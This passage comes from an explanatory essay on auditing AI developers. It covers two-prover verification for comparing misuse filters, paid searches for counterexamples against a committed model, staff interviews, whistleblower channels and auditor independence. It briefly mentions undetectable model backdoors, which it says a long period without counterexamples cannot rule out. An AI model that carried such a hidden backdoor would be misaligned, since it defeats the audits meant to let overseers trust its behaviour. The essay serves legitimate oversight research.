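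Suppose a regulator wants to choose between two misuse filters, each of which labels a request as harmful or harmless. There are 2^20 possible requests, or about a million, and the filters disagree on only nine of them. A regulator who tried 1,000 random requests would have less than a 1% chance of coming across any of the nine. In simplified form, the provers help as follows:

- **Finding the disagreements.** Each prover states how many requests the filters disagree on. If their numbers differ, the regulator asks for the count in each half of the list and narrows the dispute to a single request, much as Verde's referee narrows it to a single step. The regulator runs both filters on it and learns which prover lied.
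- **Finding the right label.** The regulator picks requests at random from the nine and asks both provers for the correct label. If they ever differ, the regulator takes that one request to a human expert, which again exposes the liar. From then on, the regulator can believe the other prover.

The regulator needs at most one expert verdict. The general theorem guarantees a model whose error is within a factor of 1 + ε of the better model's, for any ε above zero. The communication required is modest, growing with 1/ε² and with a power of the input length. With a single prover, the same accuracy would require checking the correct answer for nearly every possible input.

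The provers have to do the heavy computation. A prover that can only query two models has to go through every possible input to count their disagreements. This is easy for a million inputs, but the number doubles with every additional bit of input, and going through 10^5,301 prompts is impossible. The method also only compares models, and the better of two filters may still be bad. For now it is a theoretical result with possible uses on small, well-defined problems, not a way to audit a frontier model.

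A cheaper form of competition is to search for counterexamples. One counterexample refutes a property claim about all inputs, and the counterexample is itself an execution claim. Suppose a lab has committed to its model and claims that the model never gives a certain kind of help. A rival or an outside researcher needs to find only one input that makes it do so. Re-execution then settles whether the committed model really gave that answer, so the lab can't blame a forged screenshot or an older version. A regulator could pay for such finds. A long period without any would be reassuring only if capable people had been searching hard, and even then it would not rule out the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described.

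### Evidence from staff

Some facts that matter to a safety audit aren't recorded in a computation. Re-execution can show that a test ran and what the score was, but not that a manager dropped a second test because the early results looked bad, or that the safety team had asked for another month.

Brundage and colleagues would therefore have auditors at AAL-2 read release checklists, records of decisions and reports of past incidents, and interview people in safety, security, policy and product teams. The interviews are meant to reveal how the company makes decisions in practice, which may differ from its written policy. Learning about management also helps auditors decide how far to trust the rest of the evidence. For example, a report needs closer reading if its author's bonus depended on the launch.

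Cryptography can provide modest support for this work. If a company publishes a daily Merkle root of its decision records, it can't rewrite the minutes of a meeting after an accident without detection, though it could still hold important discussions off the record.

Staff can also tell an auditor where to look. Suppose a lab has 5,000 research projects and one breaks a rule. A random sample of 30 has a 0.6% chance of including it, while an employee who has worked on it can name it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees had brought about 17% of them to light and auditors about 10%. The figures exclude undiscovered frauds, but they suggest that an audit without a channel for employees gives up one of its best sources.

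Employees need protection to use such a channel. SB 53 forbids large AI developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing serious risks who report a catastrophic danger. It also requires an anonymous way to report such dangers inside the company. The protection against retaliation may not cover an engineer who works on something else and finds a falsified log. An agreement with an outside auditor could go further by letting any employee speak to the auditor in private, even if their contract requires secrecy.

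Testimony has weaknesses that a hash doesn't. People misremember, hold grudges and repeat rumors, and a company can coach them before an interview. Auditors can reduce these problems by interviewing several people separately and comparing their accounts with committed records. Auditors also need to be independent of the company that pays them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and that staff wait before moving between a lab and its auditor. They also propose that a non-profit body oversee auditors under government-approved standards and have the power to withdraw their accreditation.

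Much of this evidence would be missing if one state inspected another, because the inspected government can choose which engineers the inspectors meet and can imprison one who tells them too much.
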